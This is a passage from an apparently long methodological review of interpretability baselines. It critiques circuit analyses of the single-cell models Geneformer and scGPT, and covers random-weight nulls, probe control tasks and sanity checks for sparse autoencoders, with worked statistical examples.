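| 5 | 90.6% | 4,101 of 4,576 (89.6%) |
| 11 | 94.8% | 4,369 of 4,598 (95.0%) |
| 17 | 91.7% | 4,205 of 4,580 (91.8%) |

Features chosen at random would have overlapped about as much. The largest difference is one percentage point, and at two of the three layers the overlap is slightly below the base rate. The comparison is weak because it uses sets of targets instead of source-target pairs. A feature counts as a match if it has any causal edge and any co-activation edge, even if they come from different sources. A better test would check whether the same source and target are connected in both graphs, and how often that happens in shuffled graphs.

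### Layer order as a check on biology

The study reports 300 edges from features for DNA damage response to features for the cell cycle. Each edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one. Kendiukhov says this confirms that the model's layers follow biological order, since a cell detects DNA damage before it stops dividing.

This result could not have come out differently. He ablated a feature and measured the effects only at later layers, so every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one, whatever the biology. An edge from the cell cycle to DNA damage would also have a positive difference in layers. Comparing the number of edges in each direction would be informative, after adjusting for how many features of each kind he traced at each layer.

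Edges that run against biological order don't seem to count as failures either. One runs from cytokinesis, the final splitting of a dividing cell, at layer 11 to the spindle checkpoint at layer 15, although the checkpoint comes first in a real cell. Kendiukhov interprets it as feedback. That may be right, but then an edge in either direction would fit the theory.

He also ranks processes by their average layer, and finds signalling early and gene regulation late. The earliest process, a signalling pathway called the MAPK cascade, has an average layer of 0.1, but one of the layer 0 source features has that label. If the average covers all the edges in the graph, a layer 0 source with many edges would pull its process's average close to zero, even if the model also represents that process in later layers. The ranking may therefore mainly show which processes the 30 selected features at each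 layer happened to represent. Averaging the layers of all annotated features would avoid this problem.

### Agreement between two models

Only the cross-model comparison in the circuit analysis has a permutation null. Kendiukhov converted each edge with GO labels into a pair of processes, such as "cholesterol biosynthesis" to "sterol biosynthesis". Geneformer had 13,698 distinct pairs and scGPT had 3,511, with 1,142 in common. Across 1,000 random permutations of the labels, the average overlap was 107.3 pairs, so the real overlap was 10.6 times the expected number (p < 0.001).

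How to interpret this depends on what the permutations preserved, and he describes them only as random label permutation. If both models drew their pairs uniformly from the 1,126 processes, about 38 would match. The permutations gave 107, so they must have preserved some of the unevenness in the data, perhaps how common each label is. They may not have preserved which processes were sources.

That would matter because Kendiukhov chose the sources in both models by the same annotation score. The processes with the most terms in the databases are likely to score highest in both, so the models could share many source processes before any edges are traced. If 100 processes covered all of Geneformer's sources and all of scGPT's, Geneformer's pairs would fill about 12 percent of the 112,600 possible source-target combinations. About 430 of scGPT's 3,511 pairs would then match by chance even if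 their targets were random, and more would match if the same processes were common targets in both models.

With these invented numbers, 1,142 would still be more than twice the chance figure, so some real convergence is plausible, but the 10.6-fold enrichment may overstate it considerably. A stricter null would keep each model's sources and the number of edges from each, and shuffle only the targets. Even if the enrichment survived that test, the models could agree without either having learned anything about causes, because both learned from human cells in which the same genes are active together.

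Kendiukhov also reports that pairs involving disease-related processes are 3.59 times as likely to appear in both models. He defined these processes with broad keywords, including "transcription regulation", and 1,073 of the 1,126 processes qualified. That leaves only 53 processes for comparison, and they have far fewer edges (a median of 3, compared with 14) and so fewer chances to match. He acknowledges that the keywords are too broad for the coverage to mean much, but still considers the enrichment informative.

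### Checking the edges against gene knockdowns

Shared annotations can't show whether an edge has the right direction or sign. To check this, Kendiukhov used the knockdown data from K562 cells, this time with 2,023 suppressed genes. He paired each of the source feature's top 10 genes with each of the target feature's top 10. If ablating the source feature lowered the target feature's activation, he predicted that suppressing the source gene would lower the target gene's expression.

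Of the suppressed genes, 599 appeared among the source genes, which gave 282,250 pairs to test.

| Measure | Result | Kendiukhov's chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the predicted and measured signs agree | 56.4% | 50% |
| Rank correlation between the predicted and measured sizes | 0.038 | 0 |
| Source genes whose predicted targets are enriched for real responders, p < 0.05 | 36 of 599 (6.0%) | 5% |

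The rank correlation is 0.038, which explains about 0.14 percent of the variation in ranks, and Kendiukhov calls it biologically negligible. Its p-value is below 10⁻⁹², but even a correlation this weak can have a very small p-value in a dataset of 282,250 pairs. The calculation also appears to treat the pairs as independent, although they come from only 599 knockdowns.

The enrichment result is about what chance would produce. If the p-values are well calibrated, about 30 of 599 uncorrected tests should pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance, and 36 or more would pass about 15 percent of the time.

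Sign agreement of 56.4 percent looks better, but 50 percent is the right chance level only if increases and decreases are equally common in the predictions or in the measurements. About 80 percent of the edges in the main Geneformer analysis lower their target. If 80 percent of the predictions were decreases and 61 percent of the measured changes were too, random pairing would give:

0.80 × 0.61 + 0.20 × 0.39 = 0.566

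That is slightly more than the observed agreement. If most of the measured changes were instead increases, the chance level would be below 50 percent and the result would be more impressive. Kendiukhov doesn't report the balance of increases and decreases. Comparing each source gene's predictions with the results of a different knockdown would give the right baseline and also account for genes that respond in the same direction to almost any knockdown.

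Pairs of processes found in both models did only a little better, at 57.3 percent. If agreement between the models were a good sign of real biology, the improvement would probably have been larger.

Kendiukhov concludes that the models represent which processes connect to which, but not which gene drives which. The second claim is well supported, at least for predictions made from top genes. The first relies on the shared-term rate, the layer order and the agreement between models, none of which he compared with an adequate baseline. The models may therefore seem better on processes than on genes partly because the tests for processes were more lenient.

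### Tracing every feature in one layer

To remove the selection, Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated 4,065 of the 4,576 live features that the atlas lists at layer 5 of Geneformer, excluding those active at fewer than one in 1,000 positions. To reduce computation, he used 20 cells instead of 200 and measured effects at only three later layers. He found 1,393,850 edges, with a median of 284 per feature and a maximum of 2,138.

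Of the 20 features with the most edges (the hubs), 8 have no annotation. Hubs are no more likely than other features to lack one, since 46.2 percent of all the traced features are unannotated and 20 chosen at random would include about 9. The two largest hubs are both annotated, one for reducing gene expression and the other for a stage of cell division. Kendiukhov nevertheless calls the number of unannotated hubs striking and concludes that they dominate the circuit.

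His more modest statement, that annotation doesn't predict how connected a feature is, fits the data and is enough to show why the selection matters. About two fifths of the most connected features were ineligible for the earlier study, however important they were to the model. The study probably missed most of the other hubs too, since a sample of 30 covers less than 1 percent of a layer. A random sample of that size would also miss most hubs, but it would be representative.

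An unannotated hub might represent biology that no database describes or, as *Open problems* points out, a technical property of the dataset. The number of edges isn't enough to tell which it represents.

The exhaustive study reports a 27-fold expansion over the earlier 52,116 edges. That comparison is misleading because the new count includes only edges from layer 5, while the earlier total includes edges from four source layers. The paper also attributes the earlier total to 30 features when it came from 120, which gives an average of 1,737 edges per feature instead of 434. This error makes the annotated features appear to have about five times as many edges as the average feature (1,737 compared with 343).

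The difference almost disappears when both studies use the same source layer and the same target layer.

| Target layer | Edges per selected feature at layer 5 | Edges per feature, all 4,065 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 191 | 171 |
| 17 | about 62 | 63 |

Selecting annotated features therefore seems to have had little effect on the number of edges, though the smaller number of cells makes this comparison uncertain. Kendiukhov suggests that using 20 cells reduced the power to detect small effects and so may have lowered the count. But an edge has to pass a fixed effect-size threshold, not a significance test, so more edges will pass by chance when there are fewer cells.

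If ablating a source raises a target in some cells and lowers it in others, with no overall tendency, the average change across 200 cells would almost never exceed half a standard deviation. Across 20 cells, it would do so about 4 percent of the time if the changes follow a bell curve, and requiring more than 70 percent of cells to change in the same direction only cuts this roughly in half. If every live feature at layer 17 behaved this way, each source would have about 90 false edges there, more than the 63 found. The actual number of false edges should be lower because many targets probably don't respond at all. Still, some of the 1.39 million edges are likely noise, and the selected features may have more true edges than the average feature after all. Ablating the same features in a second set of 20 cells would show how many edges recur.

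The exhaustive study reports no shared-term rate, but it has almost everything needed to calculate one for features chosen without regard to annotation. If annotated features have about as many edges as the others, around 380,000 of the edges should have annotations at both ends. Comparing the shared-term rate of those edges with a shuffled baseline would largely answer the question that the 52.9 percent leaves open.

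### Shared pathways and redundancy

The same paper tests whether features from one pathway have overlapping effects. For each group of three features, Kendiukhov divided the effect size of ablating all three together by the sum of the effect sizes of ablating each one alone. A ratio below 1 is supposed to mean that the features are redundant. The ratio averaged 0.59 across seven groups with the same or related annotations, compared with his earlier figure of 0.74 for pairs.

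If features with shared annotations do overlapping work, features from different pathways should be less redundant, with a ratio closer to 1. The study's only such group, which combines DNA damage and cell division, had a ratio of 0.56. One group of fairly closely related pathways can't settle the question, but the result doesn't suggest that the annotations predict redundancy.

The ratio may reflect how Cohen's d is calculated rather than redundancy. Cohen's d divides the average change by its standard deviation, and standard deviations don't add the way averages do. Suppose three features have equal effects that vary independently across cells and add together, with no redundancy. Ablating all three triples the average change but multiplies the standard deviation by only √3, so the joint effect size is √3 times a single one. The ratio is then √3 / 3, or 0.58. For two features it is √2 /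 2, or 0.71. These are close to the reported 0.59 and 0.74. Comparing the average changes without dividing by the standard deviation would avoid the problem.

### Why he started from annotated features

Kendiukhov says he originally selected the features with the richest biological descriptions because they make the circuits interpretable. An edge between two unlabelled features is hard to compare with anything. Computing time also limited the number of features. His main Geneformer analysis took 7.5 hours for 120 features on a desktop-class chip. He estimated that tracing all of layer 5 would take about 20 days, but then found a way to reuse stored results, which cut the time to 17.7 hours.

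He lists this choice as a limitation in the first study and says that results for well-annotated features may not apply to the others. The second study is largely an attempt to address it. But his discussion of the bias mostly concerns the features that the selection left out, not the increase in the shared-term rate.

Selecting annotated features is reasonable for studying specific cases, such as whether a particular DNA repair feature affects a particular cell-division feature, but it is a poor way to estimate how often edges in the whole model agree with known biology. A random sample of 30 features from each layer would have been better for that estimate and taken the same computing time as the 30 with the best annotations.

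## Networks with random weights as a baseline

Even a fair sample of features can match outside knowledge for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. The random-weight baseline, which Simon and Zou used for their protein model, tests for this. If a network with random weights produces about as many matches as the trained one, the number of matches isn't evidence that training produced them.

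### Where the test comes from

A well-known warning about false findings comes from brain imaging. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each voxel, a small block of the scanned volume. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, including a cluster inside the brain cavity. About 8 should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels have similar values, so false positives tend to form clusters that look like active brain regions. No voxel was significant after correction for multiple testing, even at a false discovery rate (FDR) limit of 25 percent.

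Many neuroscientists did not make this correction at the time. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 74 percent of 260 relevant articles in the 2008 issues of *NeuroImage* had made it. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had done so. The study later won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about correction.

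Correcting for multiple testing was enough to remove the salmon finding because the scan contained only noise. No such correction will remove a match between a random network's feature and a particular word, because the network responds consistently to its input. If the feature fires on that word once, it will do so again in new text.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision, depend on the classifier's weights. They randomised the weights of trained classifiers, one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them.

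Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any model or training. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, a bird's outline was still visible in the maps, but the correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero when the comparison included whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. The outline remains because the method multiplies a gradient by the input, which leaves the image visible in the map.

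### Control tasks for probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Because the probe is trained, high accuracy may mean that the activations encode grammar, or only that the probe has memorised which words are nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise. A control task uses the same words and the same set of labels as the real task, but gives each word a label at random. If "dog" gets the label "verb", it keeps that label everywhere it appears. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

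Their main example uses the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, and 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on random labels, so its 97.3 percent is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer are slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 percent against 96.6), but those on the second are more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

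Critics have questioned whether the control is a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in a control task, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74 percent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. Random labels are easier to learn from activations that identify words clearly, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces selectivity with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the activations, a measure that penalises complex probes.

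Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to probes that predict which intermediate states in a model's reasoning can recover the right answer. Earlier states recover it more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

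A control task randomises the labels but leaves the network unchanged, so it can't show whether training put the information into the activations. To test that, researchers have to randomise the network's weights.

### Interpretable features in untrained language models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses networks with random weights as a baseline for SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Heap and colleagues compared five versions of each model.

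| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
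| Noise control | New random numbers each time a token appears | Trained |

They trained SAEs at several layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of text, and sampled 100 features from each SAE. They gave a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, passages that activated each feature and had it generate an explanation of the feature. They then gave Llama passages with some tokens marked and had it predict, from the explanation alone, whether those were the tokens that activate the feature. The interpretability score is the AUROC of these predictions, so 0.5 is chance.

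In the largest model, the score curves for the trained and random versions overlap, while the noise control is close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions score relatively low, but the gap narrows as the models get larger. This may explain why an earlier study of one-layer models found that the scores separated trained from random networks. The SAEs also reconstruct the activations of the random versions roughly as well as those of the trained ones.

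The interpretability score isn't very sensitive to the quality of the SAE either. On the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with 2 features per activation dimension instead of 64, and 4 active features at a time instead of 32, reconstructed the activations clearly worse but scored about the same. Scores did fall sharply in later layers when the SAE was severely undertrained, on only 1 million tokens.

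What did differ was the variety of tokens that activate a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) × log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is token t's share of the feature's total activation across its top examples. With a base-2 logarithm, a feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rises from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random versions it tends to be lower and doesn't rise in the same way.

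The sample features show how the randomised and trained models differ. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model with every weight re-randomised, a layer 20 feature fires on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama's explanation of this feature, nouns for people or entities with authority over something, misses the obvious shared token. A layer 8 feature in the trained model fires on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

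Entropy alone would be a poor measure of quality, since the noise control's features have high entropy and no clear subject. Only the trained models have features with both high entropy and high interpretability scores. These features fire on many tokens, and their explanations still predict where. Counting them would separate trained from random networks better than the average score does. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find something extra in trained models. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show it.

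### Why random networks give readable features

Consistent token embeddings may explain why many features are readable in the re-randomised and step 0 versions, which have such embeddings but random weights. The noise control has trained weights, but its features are unreadable because its tokens have no consistent embedding.

A simple model shows how this information can survive. Suppose each activation vector is:

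x = Dz + e

Here z is a long list of values that are mostly zero, such as indicators of which tokens are present. The columns of D are the directions that represent them, and e is a small amount of noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z + We

The sparse list z is unchanged. Only the directions are new, and an SAE can learn those instead.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested artificial data. They packed 512 sparse features into vectors of 256 numbers, with about 5 features active at a time, then passed these vectors and Gaussian noise through a small random network. Before the random network, SAEs needed far less activation to reconstruct the structured data than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller. Random networks may therefore create some sparsity as well as preserve what is already in the input, and Heap and colleagues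 leave open which matters more. Sparsity created from noise could help an SAE reconstruct activations, but the resulting features wouldn't represent anything a person could describe.

Frequent tokens are especially easy to label. An SAE reduces its total error most by reconstructing what occurs often, and the larger dictionaries have enough features to give single tokens their own. Each layer of the largest Pythia model produces 4,096 numbers per token, so an SAE with 64 times as many features has 262,144, or about five for every token in a vocabulary of roughly 50,000. A feature that fires on "tasks" is easy to explain because the word already has a meaning.

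This could also explain why the baseline works better on other kinds of data. Simon and Zou's shuffled protein model had features for single amino acids but none that matched Swiss-Prot annotations, since no single amino acid indicates a kinase domain. Heap and colleagues cite a similar result for chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A knight fork, for example, involves several pieces, so a single token can't represent it.

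Geneformer is more like a language model in this respect, because each of its tokens is a gene and databases label genes. But a feature that fires on only one gene is unlikely to pass an enrichment test on its top 20 genes, so it is hard to guess how many features of an untrained Geneformer would pass.

With a different measure, the baseline can also separate trained language models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a network's raw dimensions, without an SAE, and scores how well they detect what they are supposed to represent, with 0.5 as chance. The last column gives the random network's advantage over chance as a share of the trained network's.

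| Model | Trained | Random weights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 36% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 52% |

The trained networks clearly do better, but networks with random weights achieve more than a third of their advantage over chance. The paper attributes this to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection.

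### A significance test against random networks

Heap and colleagues mostly compare curves. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn the comparison into a significance test. The null hypothesis is that the explanation arises from random computation. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a statistic T that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy.
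2. Apply the interpretability method to the trained network and record its value of T.
3. Create B random networks and apply the whole method to each one, including training a new probe.
4. Count the random networks, b, whose T is at least as high as the trained network's. The p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1).

This is the usual permutation formula, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. The same procedure can test a circuit if T measures how faithfully the circuit reproduces the network's behaviour.

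Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Against guessing | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Large effects at every layer | No layer significant |
| Part of speech | BERT | Well above the baseline | Only middle layers significant, with much smaller effects |
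| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia 160M | About 100 standard deviations above, for the embeddings alone | About 25 standard deviations above, in the final layers |

Two of the three findings therefore passed the comparison with random networks, though only in some layers, and the sentiment finding failed in all of them. If the threshold was 0.05, at least 5 of the 100 random BERTs must have matched the trained one on sentiment at each layer. This is plausible because the probe used the average of a text's token activations. Even in a random network, that average preserves much of the information about which words are present, and words like "awful" reveal a lot about a review.

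The sentiment result doesn't show that the trained and random networks are equally good. The trained network's advantage grew in later layers, and the test may have had little statistical power. Each probe learned from about 900 texts, and BERT represents each text with 768 numbers, so the accuracies were probably noisy and more texts would give a clearer answer.

Méloux and colleagues make a similar point about part of speech. The layers that failed still contain this information, but much of it is already available from the token embeddings and remains after passing through layers with random weights. In their view, the important quantity is how much the trained network improves on the random one.

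The geography test used a different null, in which Méloux and colleagues kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer, while the trained layers slightly improved on that baseline. The test shows that the later layers add something, but it doesn't measure the full effect of training, because the embeddings were trained too.

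The number of random networks also limits how small a p-value can be. With 100 networks, the minimum is 0.0099. A Bonferroni correction for testing BERT's 12 layers would require a p-value of at most 0.0042, so no layer could pass. Meeting that threshold would take at least 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues argue that tests against random networks need not take much compute. This is true for probes, which are quick to train. The argument is less convincing for SAEs, because each random network needs its own SAE. Published SAE comparisons often use only one random network, which can't give a p-value below 0.5. Still, a difference as large as Simon and Zou's 2,548 matches against none is hard to attribute to an unlucky draw.

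### Which random network to use

The p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, the trained network is another draw from the same distribution as the random ones. But training changes the size and arrangement of the weights in many ways, and any of these changes could affect the result. A significant result only makes it unlikely that a network with weights drawn in that particular way would do as well, so Méloux and colleagues go too far when they write that full re-initialisation leaves no "dead salmon" artefacts by design. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, more cautiously calls its random-weight models a matched reference, not a permutation null.

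Some random networks are too easy to tell apart from trained ones. Heap and colleagues found that the step 0 models differed more from the trained models than the re-randomised models did, especially in how strongly the SAE features fired in large models. They suspect that the size of the weights is responsible, because only the re-randomised models preserve it. Researchers who compare only with step 0 could therefore mistake a difference in weight size for learned features. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) raises the related concern that randomising the weights may make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a saliency map could change just because of the noise.

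Shuffling trained weights, or drawing random ones with the same mean and variance, doesn't preserve the geometry of the weight matrices. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of +1s and −1s might have rows that are all either one pattern or its exact opposite. Such a matrix projects every input onto one direction and can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 1,000. Shuffling its entries keeps the mean and variance the same, but the shuffled matrix spreads its input over many directions and stretches no vector by much more than a factor of 63. Trained weight matrices are less extreme, but they also tend to favour some directions, and shuffling removes most of that.

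A random network can also set too high a baseline. If a label depends almost entirely on which word is present, a random network may do well because it preserves word identity, while a trained one loses some of that information in later layers as it represents context. The trained network could then score lower even though it has learned a lot of grammar. This may partly explain why only BERT's middle layers passed the part-of-speech test.

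The saliency tests face similar objections. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that randomising only the top layers leaves many properties of the activations nearly unchanged, so a good explanation should stay partly the same. A noisy method can look better on the test merely because its maps change more. The results also depend on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

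The choice of comparison network depends on the claim.

| Comparison network | What it preserves | What a better result from the trained network supports |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The architecture and consistent token embeddings | Training matters, though perhaps only through scale |
| Random weights with matched mean and variance | The typical size of the weights as well | The difference is not just due to typical weight size |
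| Shuffled trained weights | Every value in each matrix, including extreme ones | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Random layers above trained embeddings | Everything the embeddings learned | The later layers add something |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Later training adds something |
| Same architecture trained on other data | A realistic scale and geometry | The content of the training data matters |

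*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists shuffling as an alternative to re-initialisation, and Méloux and colleagues suggest partly trained checkpoints. A tie with an early checkpoint doesn't mean the same thing as a tie with a random network, because the network may have already learned the pattern by that checkpoint. Checkpoints from one training run also aren't independent draws, so they can't be used to calculate an ordinary p-value.

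Training a baseline model on other data takes a lot of compute, but it avoids many of the problems with scale and geometry. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* uses this approach for its main comparison, between models trained on simple stories and models trained on computer code. For Geneformer, researchers could shuffle each gene's values across cells and train a second model on the result. Shuffling would keep each gene's typical activity but remove co-expression, so the comparison would show how many annotations depend on learning which genes are active together.

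Méloux and colleagues also propose rotating the activations at random. This is a good test of whether individual neurons have meanings, because it keeps all the information in the layer and changes only which neurons carry it. It is useless as a null for an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its own weights to compensate and reach the same accuracy.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether training the SAE itself helped, which none of the comparisons above does. It keeps the trained network but freezes parts of the SAE at random values.

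### Structure inherited from the data

A defender of SAEs could accept all this and still argue, as Heap and colleagues note, that inherited structure is worth describing. A random network performs a simple computation, because it preserves and perhaps amplifies the sparse structure of its input, and an SAE may describe that computation accurately.

As with co-expressed genes, whether the reply succeeds depends on the claim. A feature that reliably finds binding sites is useful even if an untrained network has a similar one, but in that case the feature isn't evidence that the model learned biology.

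A trained network may also rely on information it inherited from the input. Ablation can test whether it does, but a random-weight network offers little to compare the result with. Heap and colleagues note that it makes no sense to measure how much an SAE's reconstruction harms a random network's predictions, because those predictions are already very poor.

Two networks with similar match rates can also have different features. Suppose 50 percent of features are annotated in both a trained Geneformer and a random one. The random network's matches might come from a few broad terms that describe highly expressed genes, while the trained network's cover hundreds of specific pathways. Heap and colleagues found something like this in language models, where trained and random networks had similar average scores but different kinds of features. A study that uses this baseline should therefore compare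 which terms the two networks match and how specific those terms are, as well as how many features match.

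## Random feature dictionaries and data with planted features

A random-weight baseline doesn't show how much of a match depends on training the SAE, because researchers train a new SAE on the random network too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained network but randomised parts of the dictionary. They also planted known features in artificial data to check whether SAEs could find them.

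### Planting 3,200 features

The artificial data has 3,200 true features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. An activation is the sum of the features that happen to be active:

x = Σ bᵢ × cᵢ × fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is a random strength, usually near 1. About 20 features are active at a time. In one version of the data, every feature is active equally often. In the other, the rates range from about 3 in a million to 6 percent, because features in real models also range from very rare to common.

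Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE and gave each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. Nobody knows these numbers for a real model, so the test was easier in that respect. They scored each true feature by its highest cosine similarity with any SAE direction and counted a similarity above 0.8 as a match. With 3,200 random directions, the highest similarity would be only about 0.34.

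When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them, so the features can be found from this data. The other three SAEs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200, yet they explained about 67 percent of the variance.

With unequal rates, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK does better because it activates exactly 20 features for every input, whereas BatchTopK only has to average 20 over a batch.

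### How wrong features can reconstruct well

One reason is that common features matter most for reconstruction. Given the range of rates in the second dataset, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all activations and roughly the same share of the variance, so an SAE that finds only those features can already reconstruct the data fairly well. The most common 43 percent account for almost 99 percent of activations, so TopK's score is less bad than it seems, unless the researcher is looking for rare features.

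A large dictionary also offers many ways to approximate the same activation. In 100 dimensions, the best of 3,200 random directions accounts for about 12 percent of an arbitrary activation's squared length. If each further direction accounted for 12 percent of the remainder, 20 directions would account for about 92 percent. A real SAE would do worse, because its encoder has to pick all 20 at once, but the calculation shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if none of its features are correct.

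Explained variance can still be useful for comparing SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four types at two levels of sparsity on SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset with correlated features. The worst SAE explained 77 percent of the variance, with an average best similarity to the true features of 0.31. The best explained 95 percent, with a similarity of 0.83. Ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by similarity, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped.

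### Three partly random dictionaries

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three random-dictionary baselines. Each baseline restricts either the SAE's encoder, which determines when each feature fires, or its decoder, which contains each feature's direction.

| Baseline | What stays random | What the SAE still learns |
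|---|---|---|
| Frozen Decoder | Every feature's direction | When each feature fires |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | Most of every feature's direction | When each feature fires, and limited changes to its direction |
| Frozen Encoder | The pattern that each feature responds to | How strong that pattern must be for the feature to fire, and the feature's direction |

In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. If a training step takes the similarity below 0.8, the training program projects the direction back to that limit.

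Korznikov and colleagues trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of web text, using activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Most scores are averages over three training runs, but the interpretability scores come from only one.

They used three main tests besides reconstruction:

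- **Interpretability.** As in the study by Heap and colleagues, a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) describes each feature, then predicts from the description where it fires. The score is the average accuracy for 200 random features, each tested on 100 passages of which half activate it, so guessing gives 0.5.
- **Sparse probing.** For a labelled concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, the test finds the single feature that best separates examples with the concept from those without it. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only this feature, and guessing again gives 0.5.
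- **Causal editing.** The test transfers selected feature values from one subject to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone.

The headline comparisons are 0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for trained SAEs on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. Each figure comes from the baseline that did best on that test. These are the scores for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active features:

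| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. Across both models, the trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With three runs per variant, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal. Many of these results therefore don't show that a baseline matches the trained SAE, though the gaps are often much smaller than one would expect if the scores depended on finding the right features.

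### How random the baselines are

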